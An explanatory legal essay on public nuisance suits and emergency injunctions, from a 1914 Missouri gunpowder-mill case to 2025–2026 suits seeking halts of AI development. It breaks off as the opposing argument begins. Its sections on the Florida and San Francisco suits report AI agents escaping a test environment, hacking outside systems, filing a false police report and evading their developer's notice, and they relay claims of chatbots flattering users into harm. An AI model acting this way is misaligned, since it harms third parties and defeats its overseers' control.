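# Public nuisance suits and emergency court orders against dangerous AI systems

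## What public nuisance and emergency court orders are

Public nuisance is a legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, such as health, safety or the use of a road. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. Together they let a government, and sometimes a private person, ask a judge to end a danger instead of waiting to sue over the damage. In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), Leslie Kendrick recounts how American officials have brought public nuisance claims over sewage, brothels, a railway strike, tobacco, lead paint and opioids. It is a newer question whether the same tools could stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that endangers the public, and most of the relevant law is American.

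A gunpowder works outside Kansas City is a good example, because the Supreme Court of Missouri described the facts in unusual detail in *State ex rel. Hopkins v. Excelsior Powder Manufacturing Co.* (1914). The company bought fifty-five acres in 1904, and its agent refused to tell one of the sellers what the land was for. Production began in May 1905. Two villages, a school, public roads and a railway with about fifteen regular trains a day were close enough to be hit by an explosion. At about six in the morning on November 12, 1908, the glaze mill, where revolving barrels polished and dried the powder, blew up with 20,000 pounds inside as a passenger train was passing. Flying glass cut passengers, and the blast threw a metal shaft more than a quarter of a mile, broke a shop window four miles away and shattered the windows of the school, which was empty at that hour. In January 1909, Missouri's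 attorney general sued to close the plant.

### From an offence against the Crown to section 821B

The claim in that lawsuit descends from a medieval English crime. The earliest cases concerned people who blocked the king's roads or encroached on his land. By the middle of the 1300s, Kendrick writes, the crime also covered interference with a public market and smoke from a lime pit that bothered a whole town. No statute had to list the conduct beforehand; the court decided in each case whether it harmed the public enough to count as a minor offence. The category grew very miscellaneous, and William Blackstone's 1769 list includes pigs in market towns, lotteries, fireworks and eavesdroppers.

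Prosecution punished the offender, but neighbours usually wanted the danger gone. In 1752 a man asked the English court of chancery to forbid a "hospital" next door where people went to catch smallpox on purpose, since one bout gave lifelong immunity. The court refused because he had sued in his own name over a wrong to the public, which was for the attorney general to pursue. That refusal led to a compromise called the relator action, in which private complainants do the work and the attorney general lets them sue in the state's name. By the nineteenth century these civil suits had overtaken prosecutions, because they aimed directly at ending the nuisance and because a company is far easier to sue than to prosecute. Missouri's case against Excelsior was one of these suits. The neighbours, including Peter Johnson, hired and paid the lawyers, and the attorney general signed the papers after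 considering them for several days. The company argued unsuccessfully that the state was not really the plaintiff.

The usual American definition of a public nuisance today is "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". It comes from section 821B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law published in 1979 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts rely on them heavily. The Restatement's first drafter, William Prosser, wanted to keep the old rule that only a crime can be a public nuisance. The institute dropped that requirement after some members protested that it would block environmental lawsuits.

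Section 821B then gives three ways of showing that an interference is unreasonable:

- It significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute, ordinance or administrative regulation forbids the conduct.
- The conduct is continuing, or its effect is permanent or long-lasting, and the person responsible knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

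One of these can be enough, but none compels a court to find a nuisance, and the list is open-ended. The powder works case predates the Restatement by sixty-five years but fits it well. Public safety was at stake, the mill ran continuously, and the company's founders were powder experts who knew the risk. The plaintiffs did not need to show that the company had broken a law. Excelsior held a state licence, and the court ruled that a licensed and useful business can still be a nuisance in the wrong place.

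Excelsior's lawyers had a better argument, that an explosion was possible but not probable. The court answered that a powder magazine does harm in two ways, by exploding at irregular intervals and by constantly endangering whoever is near. The danger alone made it a nuisance. The judges cited an English case of 1700, in which Chief Justice Holt held that gunpowder kept in a dangerous place was a nuisance even though the kingdom needed it for defence. But this line of cases also requires the danger to be real. Chief Justice Kent of New York wrote in 1806 that "the fears of mankind will not alone create a nuisance" where no real danger exists, and English judges in 1857 required a well-founded fear that would alarm people of steady nerves. The Missouri plant had also exploded eight times by the end of 1908, seven of them in smaller accidents, so although the court said that danger was enough,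 it never had to decide the case of a plant that had not yet exploded.

The state also did not have to prove carelessness. One of the company's own experts testified to knowing of no way to run a powder mill without a risk of explosion, and the court concluded from this that careful management was no defence. It counted ten states and a federal court that agreed on this point, and three states that disagreed: Kentucky, Alabama and California.

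California law matters here because many AI companies have their headquarters there, and its statutes define nuisance in different words from the Restatement. Section 3479 of the California Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends decency or the senses, or obstructs the free use of property, if it interferes with the "comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Unlawfully obstructing a waterway, park, street or highway also counts. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

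Section 821B defines a public nuisance by the kind of right the defendant has interfered with, while section 3480, on its face, defines it by how many people the nuisance affects. The difference could matter a good deal for a chatbot that harms many users one at a time, in private. According to a treatise that the Missouri court quoted, a nuisance does not become public merely because it injures the separate property of a great many people. Courts have also split on whether a product sold to willing customers can be a public nuisance at all.

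### Abatement and damages

Abatement means ending a nuisance through a court order that makes the defendant stop or change the conduct, or pay to undo its effects. Damages compensate someone for harm already suffered. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *In re Express Scripts* (2026) explains the difference with a hypothetical from 1535, in which a man digs a trench across the highway and a horse and rider fall in. Making the man fill in the trench is abatement, and the public is entitled to that even if nobody has fallen in yet. Money for the rider's broken leg and the lame horse is damages. To get it, the rider has to bring a separate suit and show a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from the public's.

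The powder explosion produced both sorts of case. Ethel Schnitzer, a train passenger thrown from her seat by the blast, won a jury verdict in a suit that called the plant a continuing public nuisance (*Schnitzer v. Excelsior Powder Mfg. Co.*, Missouri Court of Appeals, 1912). Clara Liggett, another passenger on a train caught by an explosion there, kept her award on appeal (*Liggett v. Excelsior Powder Manufacturing Co.*, Supreme Court of Missouri, 1918). The company had also paid thirty-eight people a total of $348.07, an average of just over nine dollars each, for damage such as broken windows and cracked plaster. Only the attorney general's suit, not these awards and payments, could force Excelsior to move its powder.

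Abatement is harder to distinguish from damages when the order is to pay for a clean-up. In the Express Scripts case, 120 West Virginia local governments sued a company that manages prescription-drug benefits, alleging that it had helped flood their communities with opioids. They wanted an "abatement fund" to remove the oversupply, treat addiction and educate the public. The Fourth Circuit held that treatment and education address harm further downstream, so money for them counts as damages. This matters because a judge alone can order abatement, whereas a defendant facing a damages claim in federal court has a constitutional right to a jury. A California court drew a similar line over lead paint. It approved a fund for removing paint from homes on the basis that the fund would not compensate anyone already poisoned, according to *Abatement Isn't a Piggybank for Nuisance Plaintiffs* (2022),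 a Bloomberg Law article from a defence law firm. Kendrick, by contrast, would allow redress for past harm alongside abatement, pointing out that American courts have permitted damages in such suits for decades.

Abatement is the remedy that matters most to someone who wants to stop an AI system, because it addresses future harm and does not depend on adding up each victim's losses.

### Orders before, during and after the case

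Lawsuits are slow. Missouri's attorney general filed suit on January 22, 1909, the mill reopened in February, and the trial judge then ruled for the company. The appeal court ordered the mill closed in 1914, more than five years after the explosion. Courts can issue faster orders when waiting that long would be too dangerous.

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order (TRO), the quickest of these orders, in days or hours, and it lasts until both sides can argue properly. After that argument, the judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Florida calls this a temporary injunction. If the plaintiff wins, the court can grant a permanent injunction. In federal court, all three fall under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*.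 State courts have their own versions of the rule.

Suppose the powder case had come up under Rule 65. The time to ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO) would have been January 1909, when the mill stood idle but was a few weeks from starting up again. A judge may grant a TRO without notice to the defendant only if two conditions are met. An affidavit or sworn complaint must set out specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and why the court should not require it. Irreparable harm is harm that money paid after trial could not make good, and injuries to a roomful of schoolchildren would qualify. The notice condition looks harder to meet, because with weeks left before the mill restarted, a judge would probably have asked why nobody had told the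 company.

A TRO granted without notice lasts no more than 14 days. The judge may extend it for a similar period for good cause, or for longer if the defendant agrees. The defendant can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice or less. Once a judge grants such a TRO, the judge must hold a preliminary injunction hearing as soon as possible, ahead of almost everything else on the calendar. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side, and Rule 65 sets no expiry date for it.

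The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California. Under *Winter* a court asks four things:

1. Is the plaintiff likely to succeed on the merits?
2. Is the plaintiff likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction?
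3. Does the balance of hardships favour the plaintiff?
4. Is an injunction in the public interest?

The justices lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. They called a preliminary injunction an extraordinary remedy that no plaintiff gets as of right, and they held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. It is hard to say how that standard applies to an improbable catastrophe.

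A party that obtains a TRO or a preliminary injunction must also give security, a sum to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Rule 65 exempts the federal government from this requirement and does not mention the states. Every order must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. It binds the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them, if they have actual notice of it.

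At the final stage the powder company, Excelsior, argued that closing the works would cost it far more than the works cost anyone else. The Missouri judges "emphatically" refused to deny a remedy for substantial and irreparable damage on that ground, but they compared the losses anyway. They put the loss in land value at $75 an acre within half a mile of the glaze mill, $37.50 in the next half mile and $12.50 in the mile beyond, which came to over $160,000. Excelsior stood to lose about $90,000 on its buildings and machinery. A modern judge considering a preliminary injunction would have to make that comparison.

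The decree closed the plant, but the trial court was to modify it if Excelsior could later show that it could keep its explosives in quantities too small to endanger anyone outside its grounds. The company had the burden of proving safety once the state had proved the danger.

### What a plaintiff could ask a court to stop

Since an order has to name the act it forbids, a plaintiff suing an AI company must decide exactly what the company should stop doing. A request to "make the system safe" would be far too vague. The possible requests range from very small to very large.

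The smallest order concerns one user's access. Someone whose former partner is using a chatbot to plan a campaign of harassment might ask the court to make the company close the former partner's account and refuse to open another. The company would lose one customer, and other users would be unaffected. A threat to a single person is a poor fit for public nuisance, so a request like this would more naturally rest on another claim.

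A plaintiff might instead seek an order disabling one feature for all users, such as the generation of sexual images of real people or the ability to act on websites without supervision. The equivalent in the Missouri case would have been an order to remove the dynamite, which Excelsior stored 150 feet from the railway, but not the blasting powder. Such an order is difficult to draft because a general-purpose AI model, the trained program at the core of the system, uses the same machinery for many different things, and the harmful use may be hard to separate from the others.

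An order against public release would keep a model off the market or withdraw one that people already use. The plaintiff has to justify taking away the model's harmless uses along with its dangerous ones. The old cases expected a powder mill to move somewhere remote, and the closest equivalent for an AI model would be for the developer to keep it in-house. That is no longer possible once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because strangers can then run their own copies, and an order against the developer does not ordinarily bind them.

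The most far-reaching request is to stop the training of the next model, the long computation that produces it. Excelsior bought another forty acres next door at about the time of the explosion, and an order not to build there would have been similar. Because nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet, the evidence would have to come from earlier models, expert opinion and the developer's own forecasts. Lawyers call a threatened nuisance that has not yet happened an anticipatory nuisance, and a court will forbid one only if the threat is close enough.

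A "halt order" is a court order that stops the release or training of a whole AI system. An order to close an account or switch off a feature is not a halt order. The serious disagreement is about halt orders. Some people think courts already have the power to issue them against dangerous AI systems and should use it now. Others think courts are the wrong body to judge the risks of a technology before it has done harm. A third group accepts that emergency halts may be necessary but wants them to be based on statutes written for the purpose.

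## The case for court-ordered halts, as plaintiffs have argued it since 2023

Plaintiffs who have asked judges for halts are pressing hardest for the first view, that courts can and should stop dangerous AI systems now. Since 2023 their requests have grown from a freeze on one company's products to a ban on new models from five developers, and their evidence has changed from predictions to a list of break-ins. None had won a halt order by mid-November 2026.

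Two early suits asked for a halt alongside other remedies. In *P.M. v. OpenAI* (2023), anonymous plaintiffs objected to OpenAI's use of personal data from the internet to train its chatbot, ChatGPT. They asked a federal court in California to freeze commercial access to the company's products until it had safeguards in place, but withdrew the case within three months. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), two Texas families blamed a chatbot service for harm to their children and asked a federal court to take it offline until the company had fixed it. No judge granted either request. Both sets of plaintiffs were complaining of something that had already happened to them, while the next suit was mostly about what might happen.

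### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and law instructor in Hawaii, had worked on AI policy for several years and had tried unsuccessfully to bring in state safety legislation. On May 6, 2025, he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. According to *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025), he sought an injunction that would halt OpenAI's products and services, in Hawaii only, until the company could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures".

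Hunt made five claims, the first of which was public nuisance. The second relied on the public trust doctrine, which comes from a clause in Hawaii's constitution requiring the state to conserve its natural resources. The other three were product claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. Hunt cited warnings about advanced AI from experts and from OpenAI's own leaders, and accused the company of removing significant guardrails against misinformation in April 2025. He described a wide range of possible harms, from lost professional jobs and a disrupted tourist trade to the misuse of Hawaiian language and cultural knowledge.

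OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Hunt had suffered no injury and that an order against OpenAI would do nothing about other companies' systems. It also argued that the dispute was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, and that his claims failed as a matter of law in any case.

On September 17, 2025, the court dismissed the suit because Hunt lacked standing. For a federal court to hear a claim, the plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that is linked to the defendant's conduct and that a court order would likely remedy. The court found Hunt's injuries too speculative. It required harm that was "certainly impending", and it cited eight passages that described the harm with words such as "could", "may" and "potential". It also found nothing to distinguish Hunt from any other resident of Hawaii. He argued that his expertise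 in AI safety gave him a personal stake, but federal courts had rejected similar arguments before.

Hunt also failed to show that the order would help, because other companies with comparable systems could carry on in Hawaii if OpenAI left. He replied that OpenAI dominated the market and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though nobody knew how much new rules would reduce global warming. The Hawaii court answered that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, but no statute gave Hunt a comparable right.

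In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The court accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The Hawaii court later quoted that line with approval.

Hunt's emergency request never got a hearing. He had filed a motion for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction with his original complaint, but the motion lapsed when he replaced that complaint two weeks later. He asked for the same orders at the end of the new complaint, but the federal rules require a separate motion, and he did not file one.

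The court in *Hunt* did not decide whether an AI system can be a public nuisance or whether the case was a political question. Only the public trust claim could not be fixed by amendment, because the doctrine imposes duties on the state government and OpenAI is a private company. The court gave Hunt until October 8, 2025, to refile the nuisance and product claims, since he "could conceivably" plead a concrete injury. It warned that it might not let him amend again if he still failed to show standing.

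So *Hunt* roughly showed that a better case would need a plaintiff entitled to speak for the public, a court outside the federal system, and evidence of events that had already happened. The suits of 2026 have all three to some degree, whether or not their lawyers had *Hunt* in mind.

### Florida v. OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He announced it as the first state-led case against the company. Because an attorney general can sue over a wrong to the public, Uthmeier did not need to have been injured himself.

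The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection statute, and asks the court to abate "a dangerous public nuisance". The state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. It says ChatGPT has several million users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The state also wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he decided which features went into the product and disregarded the risk to human life.

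Much of the complaint is about advertising. The lawyers quote Altman's description of GPT-5, one of OpenAI's models, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and describe a campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm. They contrast these claims with a study that found errors in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. This is decent evidence for barring OpenAI from calling ChatGPT reliable, but it does little to justify an order against building the next model.

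The lawyers deliberately filed in state court in Highlands County, relied only on Florida law, and disclaimed any federal claim that might be read into their filing. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The return to state court mattered because the standing requirement that defeated Hunt comes from the part of the U.S. Constitution that governs federal courts, and state courts apply their own rules about who may sue.

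Two weeks after that report, on September 28, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary (that is, preliminary) injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the state wants OpenAI to do while the case continues:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
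- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- make ChatGPT less human-like, for instance in its use of the first person, and stop it prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first of these is a halt order. The other four would change who may use ChatGPT, how it behaves or what OpenAI tells the public about it, and they follow naturally from the June complaint. A judge could grant those four and refuse the first.

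The halt is easier to defend than a flat ban because OpenAI could go on building models if it accepted independent guardrails. But an injunction requiring "independent safety guardrails" would leave someone to decide who counts as independent, what the guardrails must prevent and who checks that they work. A Reuters report, published by Claims Journal as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), describes the same request as a bar on development without outside oversight. That is a slightly different requirement, since a model could have an outside inspector but few technical restrictions, or the reverse.

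#### The incidents

The evidence for the halt comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions, began entering other people's computers. According to Stan, Florida's lawyers cite a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack U.S. government websites. They also cite an agent's access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) adds that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge, which may matter more to a judge than the number of incidents.

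These events support Florida's case in a way that Hunt's predictions could not support his, because they actually happened, had identifiable victims, and were not intended by OpenAI. A company that learns late that its product has been inside someone else's server will find it hard to argue that it has the product under control.

They also fit the case poorly. The Hugging Face breach took place in July, after Uthmeier had sued, and the June complaint opens with school shootings, suicide and deceptive marketing. It asks the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". A temporary injunction has to serve the claims in the case, so the judge may well ask what an intrusion into an Australian website has to do with deceiving consumers in Highlands County. Nuisance law fits the intrusion better, but the state would still need to show that the danger reaches the Florida public.

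#### "Tie them to the mast"

Florida's lawyers describe their motion against OpenAI as a rare request for an injunction that the defendants have themselves endorsed. Several AI executives, including Altman, had publicly supported slowing down, and the lawyers write, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The line alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the motion if the calls for a slowdown were sincere.

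This argument is excellent rhetoric, and it has some legal force because, when the court balances the hardships, a defendant who has publicly favoured slowing down will struggle to claim that slowing down would be a disaster.

But the analogy breaks down because Ulysses commanded the only ship in the story, while an order against one AI developer leaves its rivals free to continue. A developer that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, so an executive can sincerely want a rule for the whole industry and still oppose an order against one company. OpenAI answered along these lines when its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Reuters that the company would work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The answer is self-serving, but it is close to the point on which Hunt lost, that stopping OpenAI would leave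 similar systems running.

Florida cites the developers' calls to slow down as evidence that they would welcome an injunction, but a separate lawsuit treats the same calls as evidence of a conspiracy. On September 21, a week before Florida's motion, Scripps News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust case alleging that four developers had coordinated a slowdown to the detriment of paying subscribers. This arguably helps Florida, because a judge's order is not a private agreement between competitors, and a company that sincerely wants to slow down might prefer to be under one.

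#### The pause

After the filing, Pusateri said that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The company had therefore already done much of what the state wanted a judge to order. The timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause, because the intrusions, the press coverage and the other investigations were also reasons to stop.

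Florida can cite the pause as proof that OpenAI is able to stop without collapsing. OpenAI can argue that the pause leaves no emergency to justify a fast order. Judges tend to be wary of this argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over. That concern seems to apply here, since OpenAI has promised to resume when the safeguards are ready and will itself decide when that is. When Reuters checked court records in mid-November, the judge had still not ruled on the motion.

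### The eight state suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also notes that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023.

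These cases are mainly about consumer protection. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They claim that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. The states can win these deception claims without proving a public nuisance.

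These suits also include a request for a halt, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models, meaning models that take part in building better versions of themselves, unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Reuters attributes this request to the states' lawsuits in general, while Xinhua attributes it only to some of the demands. The request fits oddly with complaints about a product already on sale, such as the one that ChatGPT flatters teenagers, because it concerns systems that OpenAI has yet to build. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) suggests a connection, since the states also blame OpenAI for agents that break into computers.

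The condition in this request is even harder to apply than Florida's. An outside inspector can check whether a guardrail exists, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is "aligned with human values", and people disagree about the values. A court that demanded proof of alignment before any work could begin might be imposing a permanent ban.

OpenAI responded much as it had to Florida. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, conceded that no system can be perfect, and again asked for policies covering the whole industry. That is a reasonable reply to the claims about children, but it does not address self-improving models.

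### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

The broadest request came on November 12, 2026, when four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Suing five companies at once partly answers the objection that a halt would only let competitors take the market, although developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue their work.

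#### How the nuisance claim works

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* brings the nonprofits' public nuisance claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets certain plaintiffs seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice. The UCL does not list such practices, so a plaintiff must show that the business is breaking some other law. The complaint argues that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, and that a nuisance committed in the course of business is an unlawful business practice.

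The nonprofits bring their public nuisance claims through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) because a private person who sues directly for public nuisance must usually show a special injury. The UCL has a separate test, which the nonprofits hope to meet by arguing that they have had to divert resources from other work.

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. This accusation closely follows section 3479 of the California Civil Code, and it fits hacking well. If an AI agent breaks into a library's servers, the library cannot use its property freely, and that harm is clear without predicting a global catastrophe. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the nuisance affects enough people at once to count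 as public.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build better AI systems
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most or all mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would go well beyond them
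3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The last two are the strongest because they describe things that have happened. The complaint opens with an incident in July in which hundreds of agents escaped a supposedly protected environment inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to find out. The nonprofits then list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The last two incidents involved Anthropic's models, so the problem extends beyond OpenAI. But none of the incidents involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, and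 a judge would want to know what those three have done.

The first two practices consist of research, and research on self-improving AI has no victims yet whom the plaintiffs could bring to court, so they need the law of anticipatory nuisance. In describing the third practice, the plaintiffs come close to assuming that the companies' systems pose catastrophic risks. They have to prove this, and it will be the main dispute in the case.

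#### The order

Swenson describes a request that the judge stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Reuters describes a requested bar on further development of products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Either would be the largest halt order any of these plaintiffs has sought, and would cover training as well as release.

Both accounts describe a request to stop, but neither mentions a test that the companies could pass to start again. The Missouri decree against the Excelsior powder works did include a way to resume. A similar clause would make a halt on AI much easier to defend, and it would put the burden on developers to prove that what they wanted to build was safe.

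Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of November 13, the day after the filing.

### What the executives' warnings prove

All the main suits quote AI executives against their own companies, but the nonprofits do it most thoroughly. This is a sample from the opening pages of their complaint.

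| Company | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Remark in 2015 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: about a 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Remark in 2025 |
| Anthropic | The whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident | Securities filing, November 2026 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk: AI could lead to "civilization destruction" | Television interview in 2023 |
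| Google | AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | Research paper from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, in 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping humanity in control | Public statement |

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The main exception is a party's own words when the other side uses them, so most of this material will probably be admitted. Some may be excluded, such as an essay the nonprofits also quote, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman published it in February 2015, more than nine months before OpenAI announced its founding, so the essay probably doesn't count as the company's own statement. Florida avoids this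 problem by suing Altman personally.

Once admitted, executives' years of warnings about catastrophe are good evidence that they knew it was possible. Under the Restatement, that knowledge can count towards a finding of public nuisance.

These statements are weaker evidence of the danger itself. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate about the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies, governments and criminals might do with it, so a judge cannot infer from it how likely Anthropic's next model is to hurt anyone. Altman's remark about the end of the world continued, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created", which sounds more like a dark joke than a forecast. Zuckerberg's words are so mild that they barely amount to an admission, which leaves Meta in a better position than the others. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, which makes the securities filing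 look more solid but also encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic considers such a disaster possible, but it is little evidence of how likely one is.

The plaintiff in *Hunt* also quoted warnings from OpenAI's leaders, and the court remarked that the company did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. But it dismissed the case because a general admission of risk does not show that any particular person faces imminent injury.

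The nonprofits allege that the companies know of no reliable method for controlling their systems. If an Anthropic or OpenAI engineer said so under oath about a particular model, that admission would help plaintiffs most, more than any number of remarks about the apocalypse. The Missouri judges had a similar admission from the powder company's own expert, who knew of no risk-free way to run a mill.

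If plaintiffs use every frank statement about risk as an exhibit, company lawyers will tell executives to stop making such statements. The public will then know less, and future plaintiffs may find fewer statements to quote, but that is not a reason for a court to ignore them.

### The argument these suits share

The suits differ in their statutes and plaintiffs, but the strongest argument for a halt is much the same in all of them. The danger is grave, and the people creating it have admitted it. No public authority has stopped them. Swenson writes that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. Waiting to sue is pointless if the harm is large enough, because money does not bring back the dead and there might not be enough of it to pay the damages. The nonprofits' best evidence on this last point is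 Anthropic's own statement about the insurance industry. If no insurer can cover the loss, damages will not compensate the victims, and the threat of them may not deter the company. An order issued before the harm is then the only useful remedy, and judges have issued such orders against dangerous businesses for centuries.

This is a serious argument. The companies cannot easily dispute how grave the risk is without contradicting their own leaders, and the point about damages seems right for any true catastrophe. The claim that nobody else is acting is weaker than when Hunt made it in 2025. Bot Mutiny notes reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main U.S. consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The Democrats' victory in that November's congressional elections may also lead to legislation, but until a bill passes,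 neither it nor an investigation stops a training run.

The plaintiffs' argument is weakest where it moves from a general danger to an order against a particular act. To get a halt, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge that a particular company's next model is likely to cause irreparable harm soon, and that the order would prevent it. The executives' warnings do not establish any of that. The hacking incidents come closer, and the plaintiffs compare them to small explosions that come before a big one. That reasoning worked in Missouri because the smaller accidents and the great blast had the same cause, gunpowder in a mill. The plaintiffs think the AI incidents also share a cause, developers' inability to control what they build, and that the same failure in a stronger model would be disastrous. They may be right, but this is a contested scientific claim, and the incidents so far have mostly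 ended in unauthorised access and embarrassment.

The incidents also support narrow orders more readily than broad ones. If agents keep escaping from test environments, the obvious order would require developers to keep them off the internet during tests, report every escape promptly and let outsiders inspect the containment. A judge who can address the proven harm that way has little reason to stop five companies from building anything new. To justify a broader order, the plaintiffs would have to show that containment will not hold for the next generation of models. Any evidence of that is mostly in the developers' own test results and internal messages. Plaintiffs can usually demand those documents only if their case survives the first motion to dismiss and reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

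## The case that courts should not judge technological risk in advance

The nonprofits in San Francisco are asking one judge to decide, among other things, whether AI developers can control models that nobody has built yet. Opponents of halt orders think no judge should decide that. A person can agree with them and still believe the danger is real, since their objection is about who should decide. Most of their arguments come from older American disputes over nuclear power and climate change. Some apply to any court and others only to federal courts, which matters because the attorneys general and nonprofits who sought halts in 2026 relied on state law.

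### Judges without scientists

The usual starting point is *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five large electricity producers, alleging that global warming was a public nuisance and that the producers' carbon dioxide contributed to it. The plaintiffs asked a federal judge to cap each producer's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

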